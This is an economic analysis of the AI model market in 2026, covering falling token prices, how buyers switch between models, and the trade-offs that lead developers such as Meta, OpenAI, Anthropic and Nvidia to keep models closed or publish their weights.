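The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks the price of language models after adjusting for their performance on standard tests. Its index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Over the same period, the number of developers rose from 9 to 47 and the number of language models on sale from 22 to 453.

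A job can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price falls by 80% but an agent uses ten times as many tokens as a chatbot did, the job costs twice as much. The OECD warns that agents could raise the total cost of using AI in this way. Developers' revenue can therefore grow quickly while their prices fall sharply.

The average price American businesses pay for AI models fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp data reported by Roytburg. Part of the fall came from price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model. The rest came from customers choosing cheaper models. For example, a company that buys half its tokens at $2 per million and half at 20 cents pays $1.10 on average. If it buys only 30% at the higher price, its average falls by about a third, to 74 cents, even though no developer has lowered a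 price.

The average price on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July because customers switched to cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same. Developers of expensive models lose sales when customers switch, but their margin on each remaining sale doesn't shrink as it would in a price war.

Anthropic has kept its prices higher than most. In July, its average token on the gateway cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. That ratio exaggerates any difference in margins, since stronger models usually cost more to run and Anthropic doesn't sell the cheapest kinds of models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power but that its edge is shrinking. By September, businesses on Ramp were paying Anthropic 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents.

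OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's enterprise revenue grew 32% between June and July. Roytburg thinks the growth came from taking a larger share of the market. Friar would also like to charge enterprise customers for completed work instead of tokens. This might protect margins, because customers would find it harder to compare suppliers, and OpenAI could keep the savings when its running costs fell.

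Developers' overall results don't show how much rent they earn, because a company can lose money and still have a model that is very valuable to keep secret. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 includes the cost of developing future models. A developer deciding whether to publish an existing model has already paid to train it, and by publishing would lose the gross profit on its sales. At the 30% gross margin estimated for GPT-5, Anthropic's $17.0 billion of revenue that quarter would have yielded $5.1 billion in gross profit.

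### How buyers switch and combine models

Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and customers do it often. Among teams that used more than ten million tokens in both June and July, three quarters moved at least a tenth of their usage to different models, and three fifths moved at least a quarter of it. By November, a model on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026).

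Developers lose customers much more slowly than models do. Anthropic's share of gateway spending was at least 61% in every month from December 2025 to August 2026. In August, nine out of ten teams that had been using its Fable 5 model cut back, but more of them switched to Anthropic's own Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Fable 5.

The largest teams on the gateway, which send at least ten million requests a month, regularly use 35 models on average, compared with three for teams that send 1,000 to 10,000. Using this many models limits lock-in, but the models in one application don't all compete with each other. A customer service program might use a small model to sort incoming questions, a stronger one to answer the hard ones and a third to read screenshots. Making the sorting model cheaper would not take any work from the stronger one.

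Vercel's explanation is that buyers first decide how good a model the task requires, then choose within that tier on price. This fits the large differences between uses. In April, Anthropic received 26% of spending on consumer applications but 87% of spending on back-office work, where a mistake can have legal or financial consequences. That 87% share alone puts the HHI for back-office work at 7,569 or more. By July, Anthropic also received more than 80% of spending on coding agents. If economists treated these uses as separate markets, some would look winner-take-most, although the gateway as a whole offers customers plenty of choice.

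Most firms spread their usage across models less than the gateway's heaviest users do. More firms now use several models, but the majority still concentrate their usage on one. Preliminary estimates put the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI models just above one, so a 10% price cut increases usage by only a little more than 10%. If models were interchangeable and buyers were attentive, even a small cut should bring a developer many new customers.

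Demand responds so weakly to price that cutting prices is expensive. Suppose a developer sells 100 units at $1 each, each unit costs 60 cents to run, and the elasticity is 1.1. A 10% price cut raises sales to about 112 units. Revenue rises by about 1%, but gross profit falls from $40 to about $34. Developers that cut prices anyway may be reacting to lower running costs, or may expect to gain more customers in the long run than these short-run estimates show.

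### Why cheaper open models do not win more business

Open models cost about 90% less than closed models that score equally well on tests, yet they don't have a larger share of the market. One explanation is that these tests miss things buyers care about. Mozilla cites a test in which a model has to find several facts scattered through a very long text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm searching thousands of pages of evidence might reject the open model however little it cost.

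Mozilla's survey of developers also found practical obstacles. Half the respondents used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Open models were more widely used, but they reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers complained about security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and a lack of specialised support (22%) more often than about poor performance (17%). Closed models typically come with the security certifications and privacy terms that large companies require.

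Larger companies got closed models into production more often than small ones did, but they were no better at deploying open models. Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is a lack of good tools rather than money. This may help explain the high open share on Vercel's gateway, where customers can use an open model without setting up servers. If so, better hosting could increase open models' share elsewhere even if the models did not improve.

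Some of the reluctance is about where the models come from. Tully and colleagues found American enterprises particularly cautious about Chinese open models, despite their popularity with start-ups. Meta's Llama was still the most widely used open model in enterprises, though it had not had a major new release since April 2025. A strong American open model might therefore have attracted more enterprises than the 2025 figures suggest.

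### Which future the evidence favours

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures of the AI market by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI |
| **Distinct models** | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |

In Generic AI, models are like medicines whose patents have expired. Many firms can make them, and the profit moves to applications and distribution. In Brent Crude AI, named after the oil benchmark, models are also alike, but only a few very rich firms can afford to make them. In Specialized Frontiers, many firms lead, each in its own field, because they have proprietary data and close ties to an industry. In Big AI, larger training runs keep producing better models, and a handful of giants earn oligopoly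 profits. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the frontier developers.

By spending, the market in 2026 most resembles Big AI. Customers pay much more for some models than for others, and the leading developers spend billions of dollars to stay ahead. But the cheap end of the market already looks more like one of the two commodity futures. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter. A supplier whose position depends on low prices can evidently lose it within three months.

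Anthropic's dominance of coding and back-office work is weaker evidence for Specialized Frontiers than it might seem, because Anthropic won those customers with general-purpose models that it also sells for everything else. A better example is Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes structured decisions inside other software and does not write text. Almost 13% of paying teams on Vercel's gateway tried Jev within a day of its launch, a faster uptake than for any earlier model, but this does not show that they came to depend on it.

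It is harder to say how much capital a competitive developer will need. The growth from 9 developers to 47 seems to favour Generic AI, but most are not at the frontier, and the lower-cost followers only have to match what a leader did some months ago. They also depend on hardware that few firms supply. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, and Gahntz expects chip and computing suppliers to do well in all four futures.

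The strongest evidence of a move away from Big AI comes from two open models released in the summer of 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and customers use them for demanding agent work that closed models used to do. They account for nearly all of the July rise in open models' share of gateway spending, from under 4% to 8.6%. By August the share was 14%. If open models continue to win expensive work, the market will move towards Brent Crude AI, where a developer still has to spend billions on training but earns only a thin margin.

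## When it pays a developer to open its model

Once a developer has paid to train a model, it decides whether to publish the weights by weighing what the model could still earn if kept closed against what the developer would gain if anyone could download it.

### The two sides of the comparison

The profit from staying closed is roughly:

yearly market size × developer's share × margin × length of lead in years

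Margin here means gross margin, and the lead lasts until customers can get an equally good model for close to what it costs to run.

The gain from opening has more parts:

extra sales of complements + outside improvements + wider adoption + lower rents for rivals − help given to rivals

A developer can gain from opening its model if it sells a complement, which is a product whose sales rise when another gets cheaper. Cloud computing is one example, because customers buy more of it when models are free. Outsiders may also improve the model or find its faults, and programmers who learn to use it may buy the developer's next product. A developer that competes with other AI companies in another market, such as advertising, may also open its model to reduce what they earn from AI. But those companies can use the published weights to build better models of their own.

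Suppose the market is worth $100 billion a year, margins are 40%, the leader is half a year ahead, and opening its model would bring a net gain of $1 billion. A leader with half the market earns $100 billion × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = $10 billion by keeping the model closed.

| Developer | Share | Margin | Profit from staying closed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant leader | 50% | 40% | $10 billion | Closed |
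| Laggard | 2% | 40% | $0.4 billion | Open |
| One of four similar firms | 20–30% | 40% | $4–6 billion | Closed |
| Largest of four, margins competed away | 30% | 2% | $0.3 billion | Open |

A winner-take-most market therefore gives its leader a strong reason to keep its model closed, while trailing firms lose little by opening theirs. If four healthy firms divided the market, each would still keep its model closed unless margins were thin or it had valuable complements to sell.

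With 40% margins, the break-even share is 5%. With 2% margins, even a firm with the whole market would earn only $1 billion by staying closed, so any firm with a smaller share would do better to open. A firm with a quarter of the market would open once margins fell below 8%.

The four firms' choices also affect each other. If one published a model as good as the rest and margins fell to 2%, a rival with a 25% share would earn only $0.25 billion by staying closed and would then gain by opening too. But the first firm to open would give up about $5 billion, so it would need an unusually valuable complement.

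The example assumes that opening the model destroys all the profit from it. If the developer kept half that profit because many customers still preferred the original service, the break-even share would double to 10%. The $1 billion gain would also differ between firms. A leader's model would attract more users than a laggard's, but it would help rivals more.

A developer can also open one model and keep another closed. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that the most successful open models will be small ones that complement closed agents. A firm might give away a model that sorts documents and charge for the agent that acts on them, giving up only the small model's profit.

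The margin is the most uncertain number. MIT Sloan describes high markups as almost inevitable when few companies supply closed models, but this would not hold if the models were interchangeable. According to another article from the newsletter Interconnects, the largest debate about open and closed models is whether users will keep paying much more for the best closed ones. The article describes coding agents as the first large market where they will.

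### Selling something else

Adoption alone does not pay for a model. According to Mozilla figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money. A company that gives its model away usually has to earn money from something else.

Software companies have done this for decades. IBM, HP and Red Hat contribute to Linux, a free operating system that competitors can copy. IBM sells consulting and other software to Linux users, HP sells them computers, and Red Hat sells training and support.

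In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Lerner and Tirole found that programmers often contribute to open-source software to fix a problem in a program they use themselves. Good work in public also helps them find jobs or investors, because outsiders can see who solved which problem. A company selling proprietary software can pay programmers from its sales, but companies such as Netscape and Sun could also afford to pay people to work on open-source projects because they benefited indirectly.

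Volunteers have less reason to do work that few programmers will notice, such as technical support or making software easy for beginners. Customers will pay for these things, so a company can give away the code and sell the support. Lerner and Tirole drew on a small number of successful projects, including Linux and the web server Apache, and warned that this made it hard to tell why others fail.

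Whether a complement justifies opening an AI model depends on how much of the extra business goes to the developer. Suppose a free model leads customers to spend another $20 billion a year on cloud computing. A company with 30% of the cloud market and a 35% margin would earn an extra $2.1 billion a year, or about $1 billion during a half-year lead. If it also had 10% of the model market in the earlier example, it would earn $2 billion by staying closed, so the extra cloud profit would not justify opening the model.

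Leisten's theoretical paper *Open (?) AI* (2025) analyses a developer's choice between a closed and an open model. As *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes it, a closed developer sells access to its model and applications, while an open one gives the model away and sells a complementary service such as hosting. Opening can be more profitable if the service has a high enough margin and the free model leads others to build many applications that need the service. Any cloud company can host published weights, so hosting is a safer source of profit for a firm with spare computers or loyal customers than for other firms.

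Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect complements, the other assets needed to sell a model, to matter more than the models themselves. They draw on the economist David Teece's older theory that an inventor whose work is easy to copy may lose the profit to whoever controls the complements. They argue that secrecy and patents will not keep new AI developers out for long, but that incumbents can do so by controlling complements such as computing, private data and ways of serving models to users.

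If Azoulay and colleagues are right, leads will be short and closed models will earn little, yet the industry will stay concentrated. A large company with other profitable assets could then gain by publishing its models. They call such a company a "rogue" technology giant. It might open its models to improve its other products, attract scarce researchers or influence technical standards, but they think it might stop once competition changed. Their argument is informal and based on past technologies, so it does not show how large the profits from those other assets would have to be to make opening a model worthwhile.

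A supplier may also open a model to weaken companies in a neighbouring business. The newsletter A Letter a Day gives the example of Nvidia, which it says is investing $26 billion in open-weight models. A few powerful developers could bargain down the price of Nvidia's chips more easily than many small developers could.

Opening even part of a product creates a free competitor to it. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes model companies that sell modular software and can open some, all or none of the modules. A company may become more closed when it faces an outside open-source project. It is also more likely to open modules that substitute for the project's than modules that complement them. It gives up less by opening a substitute, because customers could already get something similar for free, whereas it can charge the project's users for a complement.

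They also find that two companies with products of similar quality tend to choose different business models. In the four-firm example, all four firms would make the same choice because each would gain $1 billion from opening. Real firms might make different choices from one another to avoid competing for the same customers.

### What outsiders can improve

Software developers benefit directly when a volunteer fixes their code. Volunteer contributions work well if the project consists of separate modules, so that people can work on different parts at once. Lerner and Tirole add that the project needs enough working code to attract contributors and a leader whom contributors trust to accept good changes, even ones that don't fit the leader's plans.

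If one company trains a copy of a model to write better contracts and another trains a copy to write better code, the original developer cannot simply combine the two improvements, because model weights don't divide neatly into separate parts. Jamison and Yu argue that the developer benefits indirectly, through training data, bug reports and knowledge of how people use the model, all of which can help it build its next model. But outsiders may keep their data private, and whatever they publish can also help the developer's rivals.

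Evidence from LLaMA, which Meta made available to researchers in February 2023, suggests that releasing a model can at least increase outside research. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, where programmers share code, with that of 4,800 people working on software unrelated to AI. The analysis excluded Meta's employees. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

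The increase may not all be due to LLaMA. Interest in language models was growing quickly, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi found a smaller but significant rise in the days before GPT-4 came out. But people outside AI are an imperfect comparison, because a general boom in AI research would affect only the AI group. Habibi also had no direct data on who used LLaMA and is cautious about calling the effect causal.

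More research does not necessarily mean more profit for the company that released the model. Public code contributions rose clearly among academics but not among industry researchers, and anyone could use that code, including Meta's competitors.

Company involvement doesn't necessarily drive volunteers away. A study in ProMarket found that outside contributions to open-source AI projects increased after a new company began contributing, and stayed higher for the following year, in both company-led and community-run projects. However, the companies may have chosen projects that were already becoming popular.

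### Why a large lead makes release less likely

The comparison of profits predicts that a developer will keep its model closed if customers have no good free alternative. Habibi tested this on 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test marked out of 100. A ten-point lead over the best existing open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release.

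A model's own score made almost no difference once Habibi took the lead into account, as the profit comparison would suggest. Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than non-commercial developers to release a model, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to do so than other companies with similar models.

These are correlations, and developers of weak models may have been less likely to report scores. The result for large technology companies is based on only three firms, so the policy of one, such as Meta, could account for much of it. The four factors together explain just over a third of the variation in release decisions. Habibi also had no measure of each developer's market share or margin, so the regression supports only part of the comparison.

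Habibi gives a theoretical reason why large technology companies might gain more from opening their AI models. In the theory, a company owns some of the applications that use its model. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge other companies for access, but only its own work improves the model. If it opens the model, it loses those fees but benefits from outsiders' improvements. The company opens its model only when its lead over the existing open model is small enough.

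A company's size affects both what it gains by opening its model and what it gains by keeping it closed. A simplified example, which is not Habibi's own, gives the same pattern. Suppose outside improvements would raise the profits of all applications by up to $20 billion, in proportion to the share of applications that outsiders own. If the company opens its model, it gets its share of that increase. If it stays closed, it could earn up to $2 billion by charging outsiders.

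| Company's share of applications | Gain from outside improvements | Lost access fees | Net gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.95 billion | $1.9 billion | −$0.95 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 95% | $0.95 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.85 billion |

A mid-sized company gains most from opening its model. The smallest company has too few applications to benefit from better models, while the largest owns nearly all the applications, so few outsiders are left to help it.

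Habibi thinks even the largest technology companies are well short of the top end. Habibi found that IBM had the most patent applications for generating language, but that these covered only 25% of the field's technical categories. Microsoft's covered 12%. Patent coverage is an indirect measure, since many uses of AI never appear in a patent.

In this economic model, a company's size is its share of the applications that use AI, not its share of AI model sales. A company with a large advertising or office software business but a tiny share of model sales has much to gain from better models and would lose little in access fees by opening its own. A company that sells only its model has much less reason to open it.

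A closed developer would also have reason to slow down open competitors. In Habibi's model, it charges less than the price that would earn it the most in the short term, because customers who switch to the open model help improve that model. A developer with a large lead would benefit from anything that made the open community less productive, which could include regulation. A company with a small lead would rather help the community, since it expects to publish its own model.

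The main weakness is that only one company in the model makes strategic decisions. The competing open AI model has no owner that can respond by changing its price or release policy. Habibi leaves competition between developers to future work. The results explain how a lead and complementary applications affect one company's choice, but not what several similar companies would do.

### Opening now to keep a customer later

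A developer might open its model to gain customers who will later find it hard to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (November 2026 version) examines this possibility in a setting where an established developer supplies a company that builds an application, and a rival developer enters in a second period.

In the first period, the established developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how open to be. Openness includes sharing documentation and tools as well as weights, and it makes the model cheaper to adapt. But some of this information will also help the customer adapt the rival's model later. The customer also learns from using the first model, such as where it tends to fail, but this knowledge helps only if the customer stays with that developer.

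The customer stays if:

k × Q ≥ η

Here, η is the openness the developer chose, Q is how much the customer adapted and used the developer's model in the first period, and k is how much that experience reduces later costs. More openness increases use but also makes it easier to switch to the rival. A lower fee increases use without helping the rival.

The paper gives formulas for the developer's best choice. The results below use values from one of its illustrations, where openness can be at most 1.5. Fees and profits are in arbitrary units.

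| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First fee | First openness | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 9.5 |

When experience matters little, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When experience matters more, the developer can keep the customer by publishing less. When it matters even more, the developer cuts its fee and opens up again, because the extra use ties the customer to its model. Stronger lock-in can therefore make a developer either more or less open.

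The result is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate k from real companies. It assumes the two models are about equally capable, so it fits a shared market better than one with a clear leader. It also assumes a single customer and a rival whose fee is fixed at the low level. If experience with the developer's model also helped the customer use the rival's, the developer would find it harder to keep the customer.

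The high fee under full openness is doubtful too. The paper describes a developer that publishes its model and also sells access to it, as Alibaba does with Qwen. If other cloud companies can host the same weights, they will undercut a high fee, and the Harvest strategy will earn much less.

The paper also finds that a developer opens its model fully if it owns the application and the application has to use that model, since the developer cannot lose the application to a rival. This is another reason a company that profits from its own products may be more willing to open its model than one that depends on selling access.

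### Immediate costs and later benefits

Jamison and Yu tried to estimate how much developers gain from openness immediately and how much they expect to gain later. They used data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. For each model, they counted how many developers built on it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and scored its openness on six features, including its licence and how much its maker disclosed about the training data.

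One theory is that openness attracts outside developers, whose work helps the owner make a better next model, which attracts still more developers. The data give this some support. An extra hundred outside developers was associated with a score about 0.05 higher for the next model, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That is a fairly large difference, since the average model scored about 0.25. But the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak.

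Openness increased adoption of models that scored below about 0.43 and reduced adoption of higher-scoring ones. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for the best models because many people can't afford to run them themselves. Their highest-scoring model reached 0.575, so the reduction applies to a small range of scores.

They conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. If developers are choosing sensibly, they must expect to recover the rest later through better models and more customers.

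This conclusion depends heavily on how much an outside developer is assumed to be worth to the model's owner. Nobody can directly observe what it costs a company to make its model more open, so Jamison and Yu assumed that each outside developer was immediately worth 2.5 units to the owner, then worked out what costs would make the observed choices sensible. When they used those costs to estimate the value of an outside developer, they got 0.03, about 80 times less than they had assumed.

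A consistent method should produce an estimate equal to the value it assumed. Repeating the calculation until the two agreed proved numerically unstable. With starting values of 1 and 5, the estimate was again far smaller than the assumed value, and later benefits still accounted for most of the total. This makes the general conclusion more credible than the exact fraction, but each version has the same inconsistency.

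The method could also overstate future profits because it attributes the observed openness to immediate or later gains. The estimate of later gains may therefore include the effects of prestige, government support or a belief in open research. The data contain no closed models, so the study compares degrees of openness and can't show why a developer would keep its weights secret.

Jamison and Yu found a clear immediate benefit for only one owner, Qwen. Their estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The Qwen result fits the argument about complements, because Alibaba sells access to Qwen models through its cloud business, although they attribute it more generally to gaining market share.

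If most of the gain comes later, a developer has to survive long enough to receive it. Suppose $0.8 billion of the $1 billion gain in the earlier example would arrive with the next model, and the developer has a 50% chance of surviving until then. The expected gain falls to $0.6 billion, and the break-even share falls from 5% to 3%. A weak developer has little to lose by opening its model, but it may also be less likely to benefit later.

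### How rules can change the choice

A government can make openness more attractive by exempting open models from some duties that apply to closed ones. In the first example, an exemption that saved each developer $0.5 billion would raise the gain from opening to $1.5 billion and the break-even share to 7.5%. Some smaller developers would then open their models, but a leader earning $10 billion would not.

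Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse a rule of this type. The regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source, and charges the developer a penalty if it falls short. Another company then adapts the model for a particular use and shares the revenue with the developer. The developer opens the model only if the penalty is at least:

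required openness × (lost revenue + cost of release − gain in reputation − hosting costs saved)

Suppose an AI model brings in $10 billion and the developer would get half of it, or $5 billion. Full openness would bring reputational benefits of $1.5 billion and save $0.1 billion in hosting. Qiu and colleagues' economic model sets the cost of a full release equal to the revenue from the unadapted AI model, here $10 billion. If the regulator requires openness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty has to be at least 0.5 × (5 + 10 − 1.5 − 0.1) = $6.7 billion.

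The release cost is meant to include documentation and managing safety risks, but it seems much too high for most models. Without it, a penalty of $1.7 billion would be enough. In either case, the necessary penalty rises with the model's revenue, so a penalty that persuades a small developer may be only a business expense for a leader, which would pay it without making its model any more open. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer may not release the model at all.

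Qiu and colleagues find that when the original model is weak, a suitable rule can benefit both its developer and the company that adapts it, because the adapting company can improve the model a lot. When the model is strong, the rule mainly moves profit from the developer to the adapting company. The analysis includes only one original developer, so it leaves out the effect of its rivals' choices.

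The definition of openness also matters. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, but Qiu and colleagues note that a developer loses the exemption if it monetises the model. This could reduce the benefit of opening a model for companies that want to sell services around it. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) covers other policy areas that could treat openness differently, including liability, competition law, intellectual property, trade and government support.

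A government could instead require full openness, but developers may respond by raising their fees. In the third row of the earlier table, where k is 0.26, the developer keeps its fee low to build up a customer's experience. If full openness lets the customer leave anyway, the developer has no reason to keep the fee low and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer then does about 42% less adaptation in the first period, even though the model is more open. It does slightly more in the second, when it switches to the rival.

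*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* calls this an openness trap if the early loss exceeds the later gain. With the values in that table, total welfare falls by about 3%. But the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, and when k is 0.25 the same mandate would raise welfare by 6%. The example shows that a mandate can lower welfare, but gives little reason to expect that it usually would.

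Subsidies for using AI can have a similar effect. In another of the paper's illustrations, the government pays 0.5 towards each unit of use. For some values of k, the developer responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and making its model less open. The customer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, two and a half times as much as without it.

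## What developers have done, and whether the theory predicts it

The profit comparison predicts that a developer will keep a model closed while customers have no free equivalent, and will open it once they do or if giving it away helps sell something else. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made both choices under the same chief executive, so its history is a useful test.

### Meta's open and closed models

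| Date | Model | Who can download it | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers | Behind OpenAI |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | All but the largest companies | Behind OpenAI |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | All but the largest companies | Close to the best closed models |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody | Behind the leaders in coding |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | Small model for personal computers |
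| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody | Close to the best closed models |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with limits on commercial use | Behind the best Chinese open models |

In 2024, Meta got about 98% of its revenue from advertising and almost none from selling access to models. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg (2024) called Llama 3.1 405B the first frontier-level open-source model and gave largely commercial reasons for publishing it. He argued that a free Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue and that, with so much competition, publishing any one model would give away little advantage. He also wanted outsiders to build tools around Llama, so that Meta would never depend on a rival's closed model as its apps depend on Apple's phones. The profit comparison predicts this choice for much the same reasons.

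A year later, Zuckerberg cited new risks and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. According to *Life After Llama*, the model led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agent work.

The profit comparison is a poor predictor here. Meta had hardly any model sales to protect, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg had said that selling access was "not necessarily a business that we're trying to build".

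Meta's decision not to open Muse Spark makes more sense if it expected to profit from agents. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents. A rival with the weights could offer a similar agent without paying for the training. But this explanation was made after the decision. Someone who knew only that Meta made its money from advertising would have predicted that it would open Muse Spark.

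Meta had also raised its stake in AI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes a bet of more than $100 billion and a warning from the company's finance chief that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The size of the bet suggests that Meta expected far more profit from AI than it had expected in 2024. That expectation could be a reason for secrecy, although money already spent is not.

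In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to resume open releases. Meta published Muse Glimmer the same day, under a licence that ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) calls permissive. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer loses least by opening a model when it is behind.

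Zuckerberg valued a lead more highly in the essay than in the 2024 letter. He wrote that innovations spread within months, but that people want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against rules that slow American developers, but a lead that valuable also gives a developer a reason not to publish its best model.

Meta acted accordingly in October, launching the closed model Muse Wonder on the 12th (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*) and publishing Muse Spark Open three days later. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. He ranks Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open model, but below two Chinese models from the summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thinks Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety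 training. Meta had a newer version by then, Muse Spark 1.3, but would not say whether it would open it (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

An invented example shows why a company might open an older model but keep its best one closed. Suppose the best model would earn $3 billion if closed, and the older one $0.4 billion because free rivals already match it. Opening the older model would bring in $1 billion through complements and adoption. The company would give up the $0.4 billion and lose another $0.3 billion as some customers left the best model, for a net gain of $0.3 billion. Opening the best model would lose the full $3.4 billion that the two models earn, so the company would need a far larger benefit to come out ahead.

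Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, gave other reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports him saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed because of security and performance. He expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company released the model because it wants everyone to have "access to the best models", which fits poorly with the closed model launched three days earlier.

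Meta also kept a claim on some of the profit from Muse Spark Open. Lambert reports that a company deploying the model needs a separate licence if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Other open developers use similar terms to get a share of what hosting companies earn. Such fees reduce the profit a developer loses by opening its model. If they recovered a quarter of that loss, the break-even share in the earlier example with 40% margins would rise from 5% to 6.7%. But Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

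The licence also puts conditions on using the model's outputs, though Zuckerberg's essay defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta gains from that principle because it trails a leader, but it also loses because others are copying its own model.

European law probably had little influence on the decision. Kitson notes that the AI Act's exemption covers only models that are truly open source and pose no systemic risk. A model with these licence terms may not qualify.

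### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI first withheld a model in February 2019, when it had nothing to sell. It kept back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published the weights that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Profit does not explain the delay, although some researchers suspected it was a publicity stunt.

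GPT-3 followed in 2020 as a paid service. OpenAI said sales would fund its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could cut off people who misused it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not even disclose the model's size, citing competition and safety. From then on, OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry and kept every flagship model closed, as the profit comparison predicts.

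DeepSeek published R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed. He also said that OpenAI's lead would be smaller than in earlier years.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, which GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT two days later. Altman said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. OpenAI had little to lose from the release, because it was about to launch a better model and Chinese developers already offered similarly capable ones for free.

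Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. It has said that it does not want to speed up the race for more capable AI and that it must protect its weights from misuse. Amodei has also argued that open weights matter less than open-source software does, because nobody can read a model like code and somebody still has to pay to run it. On this view, the important thing about a competitor's model is its quality.

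Anthropic earns nearly all its money from its models and owns no large cloud or advertising business, so the comparison predicts that it would keep Claude closed at any time since Claude went on sale in March 2023. The comparison does not explain why Anthropic showed restraint the year before by withholding a first version of Claude, which it had finished in spring 2022, and using it for safety research. That decision let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT.

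### Nvidia and Android

Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, along with much of the training data and many of the methods. It presents them as a platform for other companies to build agents on, and those companies need chips. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia sold about $115 billion of data-centre products, and its gross margin was about 75%. At that margin, it would recover its reported $26 billion investment in open models if they led to about $35 billion of extra sales in total, which is less than a third of that year's data-centre sales.

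Nvidia gives away models, where it has little profit to lose, but has not opened CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on its chips. Much existing AI code relies on CUDA, which discourages customers from switching to a competitor's hardware and so supports Nvidia's main business. This difference is strong evidence for the profit comparison, because a general belief in openness would be a reason to open both.

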